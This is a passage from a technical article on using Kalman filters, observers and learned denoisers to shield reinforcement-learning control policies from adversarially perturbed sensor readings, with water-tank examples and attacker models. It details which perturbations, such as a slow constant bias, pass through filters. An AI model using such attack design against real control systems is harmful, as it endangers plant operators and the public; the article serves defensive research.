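# State estimators between sensors and learned control policies as a defence against perturbed readings

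## How an estimator sits between the sensors and a learned policy

A state estimator is software that turns sensor readings into an estimate of what a physical process is doing. The best known, the Kalman filter, dates from Rudolf Kalman's work in the late 1950s, and an extended version of it tracked the Apollo spacecraft (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, *AI-Aided Kalman Filters*, 2024). Engineers have mostly used estimators to cope with random noise. Neural-network controllers have created a second use, because small, deliberately chosen changes to the readings can make them act badly. An estimator placed between the sensors and the controller might filter out some of those changes before they reach the network.

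*Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) uses a test rig with two identical water tanks, one mounted above the other. A pump feeds the upper tank, which drains through a small hole into the lower tank, which drains into a container. Every two seconds, a controller sets the pump voltage between 0 and 10 volts to hold the lower tank at a requested level. The tanks, pump and water are the plant, the physical process under control. The two water levels are the state, which together with the pump voltage determines how the plant changes next. A reading is whatever a level sensor reports, including any noise or tampering. Readings differ from the state even without tampering. For example, a rig with a single sensor on the lower tank gives no reading of the upper level, which largely determines how the lower level changes next.

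The policy here is a neural network that turns its input into a pump voltage. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. The network picks a voltage, the plant responds, and the network receives a reward, which on this rig is minus the distance between the actual level and the requested one. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Much of this training happens in simulation. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes policies trained on a simulated pair of tanks and then run on the real pair, whose exact parameters were unknown. The experimenters also opened a switch that let water escape from the upper tank, which the simulation did not include. An estimator built on the same model would have the same inexact parameters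 and would also omit the leak.

There is more reason to use a neural network for larger water systems than for two tanks, which hardly need one. In the simulated supply network of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a learned policy that switched two pumps once an hour beat the simulator's expert rule, mainly by reducing the risk of overflow. The expert rule started a tank's pump when the level was below 5 and stopped it when the level was above 8.

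### Changing what the policy receives

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for an attack on a system of this kind: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An estimator bears only on the observations. The usual formal account of an attack there is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. Theirs adds a set B(s) of permitted falsifications for each state s, and an adversary ν that picks from it. One step runs like this:

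1. The plant is in state s.
2. The adversary replaces s by ν(s), which must lie in B(s).
3. The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The plant moves on from the true s, and the reward depends on what really happened.

In most experiments B(s) is a box around the true state s, B(s) = {ŝ : ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε}. The norm is the largest change in any component, so the perturbation budget ε caps how far the attacker may shift each number. The box is a convention, and *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) replaces the hard limit with a soft one. For the tank, ε = 3 cm means that when the water is at 40 cm, the policy may receive any reading from 37 to 43 cm. An attacker who always adds 3 cm makes the policy pump less, and the water settles about 3 cm too low while the reading shows the target level.

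*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two weaknesses that perturbed readings can exploit: a network can respond wildly to tiny changes in its input, and a policy can be intrinsically fragile even when it contains no network. The paper illustrates the second with a small grid world that has a goal and some traps and is solved exactly using a table. An adversary that can only replace the agent's reported position with a neighbouring cell can still steer it into a trap repeatedly.

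The way a perturbation is chosen matters far more than its size. In 2020 experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues tested a standard policy with perturbations of up to 0.075 to the normalised state values. The policy's average reward was 3,168 with clean input and 2,915 with random noise of that size, but the strongest chosen perturbation reduced it to 734.

The 2020 paper also bounds the loss in value under the best possible attack. The loss is at most a constant α times the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). That distance runs from 0, when the two inputs give the same distribution of actions, to 1, when the distributions do not overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99 this is about 19,800 times that reward, whereas two discounted sums of reward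 can never differ by more than 200 times it. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. The guarantee is weak, but it shows two ways to defend a policy. One is to make the policy give similar actions for nearby inputs, which Zhang and colleagues do with an extra training penalty. The other is to shrink the set of inputs that an attacker can produce at the policy, which is what an estimator is meant to do.

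Another reason to try an estimator is that it gives the policy a memory of past readings. The 2021 paper proves that when the adversary is fixed, the policy faces a partially observable Markov decision process, where the best action generally depends on the whole history of readings and actions. In the grid world, a history-dependent policy with only eight internal states almost cancelled the attack. However, a solver had computed that policy against one known adversary, and an adversary that could change its method afterwards might do better. The standard way to handle partial observability is to compress the history into a belief, a probability distribution over the states the plant might be in. A Kalman filter does this for linear plants.

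### The Kalman filter, step by step

Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, start from a model of the plant and a model of the sensors:

```
x' = F x + B u + w        (how the state moves)
z  = H x' + v             (what the sensors report)
```

Here x is the previous state and x' the current one, u is the control input (the pump voltage) and z is the reading. F describes how the plant moves by itself, B what the input adds, and H which parts of the state the sensors pick up. The process noise w has covariance Q and stands for everything the model leaves out. The measurement noise v has covariance R. Between steps the filter stores its last estimate x̂ and the covariance P of that estimate's error. When a new reading arrives it computes:

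```
predict      x̂⁻ = F x̂ + B u          P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q
innovation   r  = z − H x̂⁻
gain         K  = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
correct      x̂' = x̂⁻ + K r           P' = (I − K H) P⁻
```

The innovation r is the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction of it. The gain K sets how much of that difference the filter adds to its estimate.

This example uses invented numbers for a single tank. The last estimate is 40.0 cm with error variance P = 0.8, Q is 0.2, and the sensor is poor, with R = 4 (a standard deviation of 2 cm). The model predicts that the current voltage will raise the level by 0.5 cm, so the prediction is 40.5 cm, with variance 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. The sensor reads 43.0 cm, so the innovation is 2.5 cm. The gain is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the filter adds a fifth of the innovation to the prediction. The new estimate is 41.0 cm, with variance (1 − 0.2) × 1.0 = 0.8. The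 policy then acts on 41.0 cm, whereas without the filter it would have acted on the sensor reading of 43.0 cm.

The gain formula follows from ordinary least squares. Chiani and colleagues treat the prediction and the reading as two noisy measurements of the same unknown state and look for the value ξ that minimises

```
(ξ − x̂⁻)ᵀ (P⁻)⁻¹ (ξ − x̂⁻) + (z − H ξ)ᵀ R⁻¹ (z − H ξ)
```

The estimator thus weights each source by the inverse of its uncertainty. For the tank, the prediction has weight 1 and the reading has weight 1/4, so the weighted average of 40.5 and 43.0 is again 41.0.

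With two tanks and a sensor only in the lower one, the same equations give the policy estimates of both levels. H picks out only the lower tank's level, but P⁻ also contains the covariance between errors in the two levels, so an innovation in the lower level corrects the estimate of the upper level too.

The filter is optimal only under certain assumptions, some of which an attacker breaks. It needs F, B, H, Q and R, and noise that averages zero and is uncorrelated from one step to the next. The noise need not be Gaussian, although *State Estimation* (2026) lists that as a traditional requirement. Chiani and colleagues show that the filter gives the best linear unbiased estimate whatever the shape of the noise. But an attacker who adds 3 cm at every step produces an error that does not average zero, and no value of R accurately describes an attacker's choices, so the optimality theorem does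 not cover tampering. The filter still adds only a fraction K of each falsified innovation, but how these fractions build up over time needs separate analysis.

In practice engineers tune Q and R by hand, often by looking at the innovations. If Q is too small or R too large, the filter converges slowly or its estimate drifts away from the plant's true state, while a very large Q makes its estimates jumpy. Real tanks are also nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter handles this by linearising the model around the current estimate at each step, but the optimality proof then no longer holds exactly.

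### Observers and denoisers

In the worked example the variance returned to 0.8, so the next gain and every gain after it will also be 0.2. *On the design of fixed-gain tracking filters by pole placement* (2021) points out that a filter in this steady state has the same form as a Luenberger observer. An observer makes the same prediction and correction, but its designer picks the gain directly, usually by placing the poles, the numbers that govern how quickly an estimation error dies away. With one tank, a model in which the level stays constant unless the pump acts, and a gain of 0.2, each step leaves 80% of the old error. An error therefore halves in about three steps, or six seconds on a rig that samples every two seconds. The designer needs no noise statistics, but the observer provides no running estimate of its own uncertainty.

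A denoiser does not need a plant model. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) recorded a trained policy's observations while it ran undisturbed, computed attacks on the recordings, and trained a recurrent network to recover the true observations from the falsified ones. Because the attacks altered only stored data, they could not make a robot fall. A second network is trained to reproduce normal sequences. The policy receives the denoised observation if this network's reconstruction differs from the incoming observation by more than a threshold in any component, and the original observation otherwise.

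The Kalman filter models the plant with the matrices F, B and H, which an engineer can inspect. Shlezinger and colleagues warn that its performance drops considerably when those matrices don't match the real plant. A denoiser learns from data, so it can capture dynamics that nobody has written down, but Shlezinger and colleagues note that deep networks generally adapt poorly when the data change and give only limited estimates of their own uncertainty. A denoiser like the one Xiong and colleagues built also restores only the observation, so if no sensor measures the upper tank's level, the output will not include it.

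### Three arrangements

The simplest way to use an estimator is to put it in front of a finished policy without changing the policy. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018), the optimal policy is already known, an adversary corrupts the state on its way to the command centre, and the designer chooses only the estimation rule. The paper assumes that the policy is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that an error of size d in the estimate changes the action by at most a constant times d. Xiong and colleagues' defence has the same structure. When the detector flags an observation o, the action is π(den(o)).

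Classical control theory offers some support for designing the estimator and the controller separately. Under the separation principle, which *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) summarises, if the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, an engineer can design the best controller as if the state were known, design the best filter separately, and connect them to get the optimal combination. A neural-network policy falls outside those conditions. It was trained on true states or raw readings, and may or may not work well with the estimator's smoother, slightly delayed output.

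Training the policy on estimates from the beginning avoids that mismatch, since the policy can adapt to the estimator's delays during trial and error. *State-augmented deep reinforcement learning for active flow control around an elliptical cylinder* (2026) applies this approach in fluid dynamics, using a Kalman filter to process the measurements in real time and supply an "enhanced state". The drawback is that the policy then depends on that particular estimator, so retuning the filter may require retraining the policy.

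The remaining arrangement has no separate estimator. The policy has its own memory, and reinforcement learning trains memory and control together. A simple version feeds the network a short window of recent observations, an approach that *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes as common when observations are high-dimensional. A fuller version uses a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which carries a learned summary from step to step. Training does not require that summary to be an estimate of the state. It also provides no innovation, so an engineer cannot attach a residual detector, the usual alarm for innovations too large to be noise.

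In the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, memory alone did little to protect a policy against attack. Under the worst of their attacks, an ordinary LSTM policy scored 784 on Hopper, against 636 for a policy without memory. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the LSTM did worse, at −886 against −660. When they trained the LSTM alongside a learning adversary, its worst scores rose to 1,224 on Hopper and 2,485 on HalfCheetah. Most of the gain came from the training, since a policy without memory trained the same way reached 976 and 2,170.

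### Where the tampering enters

The signal passes from the sensor to the estimator E and then to the policy π, and an attacker may perturb it at different points. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the sensor reading z, the policy's action is π(E(z + δ)), and the estimator may reduce the effect of δ. If the attacker instead adds δ to the estimator's output, the action is π(E(z) + δ). The estimator gives no protection in this case, however good it is, because the policy's input is shifted by the full δ.

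In the tank example, the difference is between a false signal on the sensor cable and a false number in the controller's memory or in the network message that carries the estimate. If the estimator and the policy run on the same computer, an attacker who can overwrite the estimate could probably overwrite the pump voltage too, and would have little reason to falsify readings. An attack on the estimate matters more when the two run on different machines. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) assumes an attacker who cannot access the learned controller but can inject false data into its inputs, using perturbations small enough to pass the grid's check for bad data.

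Zhang and colleagues remarked in 2020 that ν can stand for worst-case measurement noise or for uncertainty in state estimation, so the same formal model covers tampering before or after an estimator. Their experiments, and many that follow them, add the perturbation directly to the policy's input. A test of an estimator has to perturb the sensor readings instead, which makes the attack budgets no longer comparable. In the robot simulations, the attacker may shift every component of the state by up to ε, including joint velocities. An attacker confined to position sensors can alter a velocity estimate only indirectly, by feeding false positions to the filter.

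### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker designs the perturbation against the policy alone. In the tank, it looks for the false level that changes π(z) the most, without knowing that a filter will process that level first. An aware attacker designs the perturbation against the estimator and policy together, looking for the sequence of false levels that does the most harm through π(E(z)). Xiong and colleagues tested both. For the aware version, they replaced π(o) with π(den(o)) throughout the attack and added a term that rewards the attacker for not triggering the detector.

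An attacker who knows about the filter also has to plan further ahead, because a false reading affects later estimates. Zhang and colleagues analysed adversaries whose choice depends only on the current state, which is enough when the policy has no memory. With a filter, the effect of a false reading also depends on the filter's current estimate. The attacker's problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process, but its state now includes the filter's memory as well as the true state.

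An attacker who is aware of the defence can do everything an unaware attacker can, so the best aware attack is always at least as harmful. If a defended policy earns more reward under aware attack than under unaware attack, as in several of Xiong and colleagues' cases, the search did not find the strongest aware attack.

An attacker may know only part of how a system is defended. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies AI agents that browse the web, the informed attacker knows how a defence works but not the network weights, on the principle that a defence should hold up even against someone who understands it. Keeping an estimator's gain secret may add little protection anyway. The learned adversary in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues needed no access to the policy's internals. It treated the policy as part of the environment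 and improved by running against it many times, and the same procedure would work on a policy with a filter in front. However, an attacker could hardly run thousands of trials on a working water plant without anyone noticing, and would want a good simulator of the plant and its controller.

Any test of this defence therefore has to measure how much protection the estimator gives, by comparing results with and without it for the same perturbation budget applied at the same point. It also has to measure the lag and estimation error the estimator introduces when there is no attack, and establish which attackers the protection works against. Protection measured against an attacker unaware of the estimator is only an upper limit on its protection against one who knows about it.

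## What a Kalman filter does to a bounded perturbation

A Kalman filter adds only a fraction of each falsified innovation to its estimate, but that fraction stays in the estimate and the next falsified reading adds more. For a plant with a single state, a few lines of algebra show how much accumulates. Suppose the plant moves and the sensor reports as follows:

```
x' = a x + u + w          (plant)
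y  = x' + v + d           (reading)
```

As before, u is the control input, w the process noise and v the sensor noise. The attacker adds d, which must stay between −ε and ε, to the reading. The number a describes how the state changes when nothing acts on the plant. If a is 1, the state stays the same. If a is 0.9, its distance from zero shrinks by a tenth at each step, and if a is 1.1, that distance grows by a tenth.

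The filter predicts a x̂ + u and then adds K times the innovation. Subtracting the new estimate from the new state gives a recursion for the estimation error e = x − x̂:

```
e' = (1 − K) a e  +  (1 − K) w  −  K v  −  K d
```

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, derive the same recursion for a plant with any number of states, without the tampering term. The control input cancels out of the recursion because the plant and the filter's model both receive it. The estimation error therefore does not depend on the policy, so the results below hold for a neural network as much as for a hand-written rule. They require a linear plant and a filter that receives the input the actuator actually applied.

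Each step multiplies the old error by λ = (1 − K)a and adds −Kd. The minus sign means a reading falsified upwards makes the estimate too high.

### Fast, slow and constant perturbations

In this example, the process noise variance is 0.01 and the sensor noise variance is 1, so the model is much more precise than the sensor over a single step. The steady-state gain K is the positive root of a²K² + (1.01 − a²)K − 0.01 = 0, which follows from the filter's variance equations. The table gives the resulting offset in the estimate as a fraction of the size of d.

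| | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One falsified reading (equals the gain K) | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.206 |
| Perturbation that changes sign every step | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| Constant perturbation, in the end | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Share of the old error kept each step (λ) | 0.862 | 0.905 | 0.874 |
| Steps until a constant perturbation has 95% of its effect | 20 | 30 | 22 |

For a = 1, the first falsified reading shifts the estimate by 0.095d. The second adds another 0.095d while 0.905 of the first shift remains, for a total of 0.181d. After n readings the offset is (1 − 0.905ⁿ)d, which reaches half of d in seven steps and 95% in thirty. If the attacker reverses the sign at every step, each addition mostly cancels what is left of the earlier ones. A sinusoidal perturbation with a period of 10 steps passes at 0.16 of its size, and one with a period of 100 steps passes at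 0.85. The filter therefore reduces fast perturbations but mainly delays slow ones, and it also delays its response to genuine disturbances.

An attacker who adds 3 cm to every reading of a tank's level would shift the policy's input by 3 cm immediately if there were no filter. With a Kalman filter that gets a reading every two seconds and models the level as constant unless the pump acts, the input has shifted by almost 3 cm after a minute. By then the average innovation, the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction, is back at zero because the predictions match the false readings.

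The other two columns differ because the model's prediction also acts on the false offset. With a = 0.9, each prediction shrinks the offset by a tenth before the next reading raises it again, and the offset settles at 0.31. A real tank drains faster when it is fuller, so it belongs in the a = 0.9 column. With a = 1.1, each prediction enlarges the offset, and the estimate ends up further from the truth than the false reading is.

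Changing the gain does not always help. The final offset from a constant perturbation is G times d, where

```
G = K / (1 − (1 − K) a)
```

At a = 1, G equals 1 for every K, so no tuning reduces a constant bias. For a stable plant, a smaller gain brings G down towards zero. For an unstable plant with one state, G is lowest at K = 1, where it equals 1 and the filter ignores its model and passes the reading straight through. Any smaller gain makes G larger, so filtering makes the error from a constant bias worse than it would be with raw readings. At a = 1.1, any gain below 0.091 lets the error grow without limit.

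The filter still removes sensor noise during the attack, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage over the raw reading. For a = 1, the mean squared error without an attack is 0.095, compared with 1 for the raw reading. A constant bias of 1, equal to the standard deviation of the sensor noise, adds 1 to both errors, raising them to 1.095 and 2.

### Why a constant bias is the worst case here

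Writing out the recursion shows how much each past perturbation contributes to the current error:

```
e = −K ( d₀ + λ d₁ + λ² d₂ + λ³ d₃ + … )
```

Here d₀ is the latest perturbation, d₁ the one before it, and so on, each at most ε in size. Since λ is positive in all three examples, the sum is largest when every perturbation has size ε and the same sign. This constant bias gives a total of Kε/(1 − λ), or Gε. If λ were negative, the worst attack would alternate in sign.

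Control engineers call this largest total the peak-to-peak gain, the biggest output that an input of limited size can produce. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, use it because it suits disturbances and attacks that persist but stay within fixed limits. In their paper an alarm limits the attacker, rather than a budget, but the measure is the same.

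If the budget instead limits the whole attack, so that the squares of the perturbations sum to at most ε², the worst sequence is concentrated in the latest readings, and for a = 1 the resulting error is only 0.22ε. Unlike a per-reading budget, a total budget does not let the attacker continue at full strength forever. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) defines several such gains for the same estimator, and they are finite only when the estimator's error dynamics are strictly stable. Converting a guarantee from one kind of budget to another requires a factor that depends on how long the attack lasts.

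When a filter estimates more than one state, a constant bias need not be the most damaging perturbation. Consider a filter that estimates position and velocity from position readings alone, with invented gains of 0.19 for position and 0.01 for velocity, which put both poles at 0.9. When an attacker begins to add a constant ε to the position readings, the velocity estimate rises to a false peak of 0.039ε per step after nine or ten readings, then falls back to zero because a constant offset in position involves no motion. The largest velocity error, 0.077ε per step, occurs when the attacker holds the bias at −ε for a long time and then switches it to +ε.

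The filter protects the policy in that case. A policy that computed velocity by subtracting one raw reading from the next could receive an error of 2ε per step, about 26 times as large. The constant bias in position still passes through the filter in full. How much a filter protects a policy therefore depends partly on which inputs the policy responds to most strongly, and whether the sensors measure those inputs directly or the filter infers them.

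### From estimation error to lost reward

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward that a policy can lose when some transformation T sits between the observation and the policy. They start from the 2020 bound of Zhang and colleagues, a constant α times a total variation distance, and replace that distance by a distance between inputs in three steps:

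1. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.
2. If the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared difference between the two mean actions, divided by 2σ².
3. If the policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant M, the mean action changes by at most M times the change in the input.

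For a one-dimensional action, the steps combine to

```
largest loss in value  ≤  (α M / 2σ) · max | T_train(s) − T_test(ŝ) |
```

The maximum is over all states s and all falsified states ŝ within the budget. T_train is the transformation used during training, and T_test is the one used after deployment. (The published constant contains the square root of the Lipschitz constant, but the constant here contains the Lipschitz constant itself, because that is what squaring the Lipschitz condition gives.) If the estimator is placed in front of an already trained policy, T_train leaves the state unchanged, and the maximum is the largest error the estimator can make.

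The formula is convenient for thinking about the defence because it separates the policy's sensitivity, M/σ, from the estimator's error. It is as weak a guarantee as the bound it comes from, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is informative only when the total variation distance is below about 0.01. If a tank policy changes its mean voltage by at most half a volt per centimetre and explores with a standard deviation of half a volt, the input error must stay below 0.02 cm for the bound to be informative. Many policies always use their mean action once training ends, which makes σ = 0 and the bound infinite. Luu and colleagues' training algorithm also learns a σ that varies with the state, so their proposition does not strictly cover the policies in their own experiments.

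The bound can also rank defences wrongly. One of their transformations rounds each component of the state to a grid. For Hopper, the grid spacing is 0.15 and the attacker's budget is 0.075. When a component is near a rounding boundary, a slight perturbation can shift its rounded value by 0.15, twice the largest shift possible without rounding. The rounded policy still earned more under attack than the unprotected one. States close to a boundary may be too rare to matter much in practice, but the bound's maximum includes them.

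The proposition also does not cover a Kalman filter, because T depends only on the current state, while the filter's output depends on every earlier reading too. For a = 1, the actual displacement approaches ε after thirty steps. Varying only the latest reading while holding the filter's memory fixed would give a displacement of 0.095ε and make the filter appear to improve the bound tenfold. The underlying theorem also covers only adversaries whose choice depends on the current state, and Zhang and colleagues leave other adversaries to future work.

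The argument works with a larger perturbation set, B(x), that contains every estimate the filter could produce when the true state is x. An adversary who can choose any member of B(x) at each step can do at least as much harm as the real attacker, and the policy has no memory, so the theorem applies again. The radius of B(x) is Gε plus the largest error that ordinary noise can cause, so the noise must be bounded too. With this larger set, the part of the bound due to tampering falls to 0.31 times its unfiltered value for a = 0.9, stays the same for a = 1, and rises to 1.63 times its unfiltered value for a = 1.1.

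### Accuracy against robustness

For a stable plant, a smaller gain lets less tampering through but makes the filter slower to correct errors in its model, so the estimate is worse without an attack. The table shows the mean squared error for a = 0.9 with three gains, without an attack and with a constant bias of 0.3 or 1.

| Gain | No attack | Bias 0.3 | Bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 (Kalman) | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.138 |
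| 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| 0 (sensor ignored) | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

Halving the gain reduces accuracy by about 6% when there is no attack and removes almost half of the bias. Once the perturbation budget exceeds about a third of the sensor noise's standard deviation, the Kalman filter does worse than a filter that ignores the sensor and relies only on the model. This comparison favours the model-only filter because it assumes the model is correct. On the two-tank rig with the open leak, a filter with zero gain would produce an estimate that never reflected the missing water.

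Al Makdah and colleagues prove that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for every stable linear plant. Their example is a vehicle that estimates its state from camera images, using noise statistics learned in clear weather, and then drives in rain. They define a filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its mean squared error grows with the covariance of the sensor noise. The lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as the permitted error rises, from the Kalman gain, which is the most accurate, to a gain of zero, which has no sensitivity.

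They also give the best gain for each compromise. Their formula can be rearranged into the ordinary Kalman gain for a sensor noisier than the real one, so the designer can add the same amount to the noise variance of every sensor channel and run the usual equations. In the example above, entering a sensor variance of 2.4 where the true value is 1 gives the gain of 0.020. An engineer can therefore make a Kalman filter more robust in this sense by changing a parameter it already has. However, their sensitivity describes the average effect of noisier readings. As they point out, it does not measure the harm from a single worst-case perturbation.

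Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, study the chosen perturbation directly. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose bound appears above.) They write an estimator as a matrix L that multiplies a finite list of readings Y, and compare two errors:

```
SR(L) = E [ |x − L Y|² ]
AR(L) = E [ max over δ of |x − L (Y + δ)|² ]
```

SR is the ordinary mean squared error. In AR, the attacker sees how the noise turned out and picks the worst δ whose total length is at most ε. Finding the worst perturbation of a neural network's input is usually a matter of approximate search, but here a short algorithm computes it exactly. When the estimator outputs a single number, the gap between the two errors is

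```
AR − SR = 2ε · |L| · E|x − L Y|  +  ε² |L|²
```

The first term arises because the attacker knows the noise and can push the estimate higher when it is already too high. This term dominates for small budgets, so even slight tampering increases the error in proportion to ε. The constant bias in the table does not depend on the noise and adds only a squared term. Both terms grow with |L|, so the most robust estimator has smaller entries than the Kalman filter.

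How much this reduces accuracy depends on how clearly the readings reveal the state. The paper measures that clarity with the observability gramian, a matrix W for which x₀ᵀWx₀ is the total squared size of the noise-free readings that follow a starting state x₀. If W has a small eigenvalue, some starting states barely affect the readings. The estimator then needs large gains to detect them, and these also amplify tampering. For example, in a rig with a sensor only on the lower tank, the upper tank's level is hard to detect because it affects the readings only through later changes in the lower tank's level.

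In simulations with two states, one sensor and ε = 0.5, the researchers lowered the smallest eigenvalue from 1.22 to 0.81 and then 0.58. Both errors rose, and the trade-off between them became sharper. They also trained a small neural network with two layers of ten neurons as the estimator, and found roughly the same trade-off as for the linear one. Their search for the worst perturbation was approximate in this case, so the network's true error under attack may be higher. This is limited evidence about learned estimators because it covers one small network on one linear plant. Linear estimators are already optimal for such plants under the standard criteria, so a network had little room to improve on them.

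Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extend the analysis to filters that run indefinitely and to adversaries that can disturb the plant as well as the sensors. For a plant with one state and one sensor, they bound how much more error a robust filter makes under ordinary noise. The bounds grow when the sensor responds only weakly to the state, and when the error dynamics are close to instability, meaning that λ is close to 1. In a numerical check with a = 0.9, the lower bound followed the actual increase in error closely, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too large, so the theory is much better at predicting when robustness will add a lot of error than at limiting how much it can add.

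### The H-infinity filter

The best-known filter designed for the worst case is the H-infinity filter. Simon (2001), in *From Here to Infinity*, credits its introduction to Mike Grimble in 1987 and explains it as a contest with Murphy's law. Unlike the Kalman filter, the H-infinity filter assumes nothing about the statistics of the disturbances. It limits a ratio, which for a single state is

```
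J = average e²  /  ( average w²/Q + average v²/R )
```

The denominator prevents the adversary from winning simply by making the disturbances enormous. Finding the filter with the smallest possible worst case is difficult, so the designer picks a number θ and asks for a filter that keeps J below 1/θ whatever w and v do. With a = 1 and R = 1, that filter's steady state satisfies

```
P = P / (1 + P − θP) + Q
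K = P / (1 + P − θP)
```

When θ is zero, the filter reduces to the Kalman filter. If θ is too large, no solution exists. For a = 1, the limit is θ = 1. This is consistent with the earlier result that a constant sensor bias always passes through the filter in full, so no filter can reduce the worst-case ratio below 1.

This design can be the wrong one for an attack on sensors. With Q = 0.01 and θ = 0.9, the gain rises from 0.095 to 0.31. The worst-case ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.1, but the variance of the prediction error under ordinary noise roughly doubles, from 0.105 to 0.203. Almost all of the improvement is in handling disturbances to the plant, which a high gain corrects quickly. A constant sensor bias still passes at 1.0, a single false reading now passes at 0.31, and an alternating perturbation passes at 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the Kalman filter. The filter is designed for a bad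 model and a bad sensor together, and here that means giving more weight to the sensor. A designer who expects tampering only in the readings has to choose weights that assume much smaller disturbances to the plant, which for a stable plant leads back to a low gain.

Simon's demonstration is consistent with this. In a simulated vehicle with a velocity sensor, the Kalman filter assumed a sensor noise of 2 feet per second when the real noise never exceeded 1, and an acceleration noise half as large as the real one. Both mistakes made its gain too low. The H-infinity filter had smaller errors in position and velocity, though Simon notes that the Kalman filter sometimes had the smaller errors in reruns with new random noise. He adds that the Kalman filter generally performs better, and that the H-infinity filter takes more tuning, with four weighting matrices and a scalar to set.

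Zhang, Lee and colleagues compared the designs on a two-state plant whose sensor had the usual noise plus a drift, a sine wave of amplitude 1 and period 10 steps. Their own filter, which minimises AR, had a much smaller error than the Kalman and H-infinity filters. It also did slightly better than a mixed design that minimises the ordinary error subject to a limit on the worst case, even though they had tuned that limit for the drift. Without drift the Kalman filter was best, and the H-infinity filter was too conservative in both settings. Over ten steps the drift has a total length of about 2.2, three times the budget of 0.75 for which they designed their filter, so the filter helped well outside its guarantee. But the sine wave was fixed rather than chosen to attack the filter, and a longer period would show the Kalman filter's weakness against slow perturbations more clearly.

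Other designs compromise between average and worst-case performance. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024) minimises the largest mean squared error over all noise distributions within a chosen distance of a nominal one. It shows that if the estimator may also use future readings, the standard estimator is optimal at every distance and the conflict disappears, but a controller has to act before those readings arrive. Stafström and colleagues want a small peak-to-peak gain, which matches a per-reading budget, but optimising it takes a lot of computation, so they use the H-infinity gain as a substitute. For one input, one output and two states, the peak-to-peak gain can be up to five times the H-infinity gain, so a filter that is good by one measure may be mediocre by the other. On 100 random stable systems, their observers had lower error bounds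 than Kalman filters under attack, and typically higher ones without an attack.

### What linear analysis cannot show about a neural policy

All of these results concern the error in the estimate, but the largest error does not always cause the largest loss of reward. The expert rule for the water-supply network switched pumps abruptly at fixed levels. A learned policy may change just as sharply at readings that no designer chose. Near such a reading, an attacker needs only a small offset at the right moment to change the action sharply, and a filter that removes 90% of a brief perturbation may still let enough through. Elsewhere, the policy may hardly react to an offset of the full size. The Lipschitz constant M does not capture this variation, because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

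The analysis also doesn't show how quickly the damaging perturbations change. The strongest attacks on the simulated robots choose a new perturbation at every step, without requiring the sequence to be smooth. If the perturbation that most harms an unprotected policy changes sign every few steps, a filter will remove most of it. An attacker who knows about the filter can switch to slowly changing perturbations, which pass through it, but these may do less harm to the policy. Whether they do depends on the network's weights and the robot's movement, and the only way to find out is to search for attacks on the filter and policy together.

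A filter can also create inputs that did not occur in the policy's training. Under attack, the position estimate may be wrong by almost the full perturbation budget while the velocity estimate is nearly right. Training on true states covers only positions and velocities that occur together, so it does little to determine how the policy acts on other combinations.

The error recursion is independent of the policy only because the plant is linear. An extended Kalman filter recomputes its model around the current estimate, so a false reading changes the estimate as well as the next step's gain and prediction. The policy's actions determine which part of the plant's range the filter has to track. For a tank held near one level, a fixed value of *a* is a good approximation. A hopping robot moves differently when its foot is on the ground than when it is in the air, so a single value of *a* cannot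 describe both phases.

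## Lag, estimation error and lost stability margins

A filter that responds weakly to false readings also responds weakly to true ones. Take the one-state filter with a = 1 and a gain of 0.095, and let the plant drift by r per step for a reason missing from the model. The drift acts like process noise that always equals r. Leaving out the random noise, the estimation error follows

```
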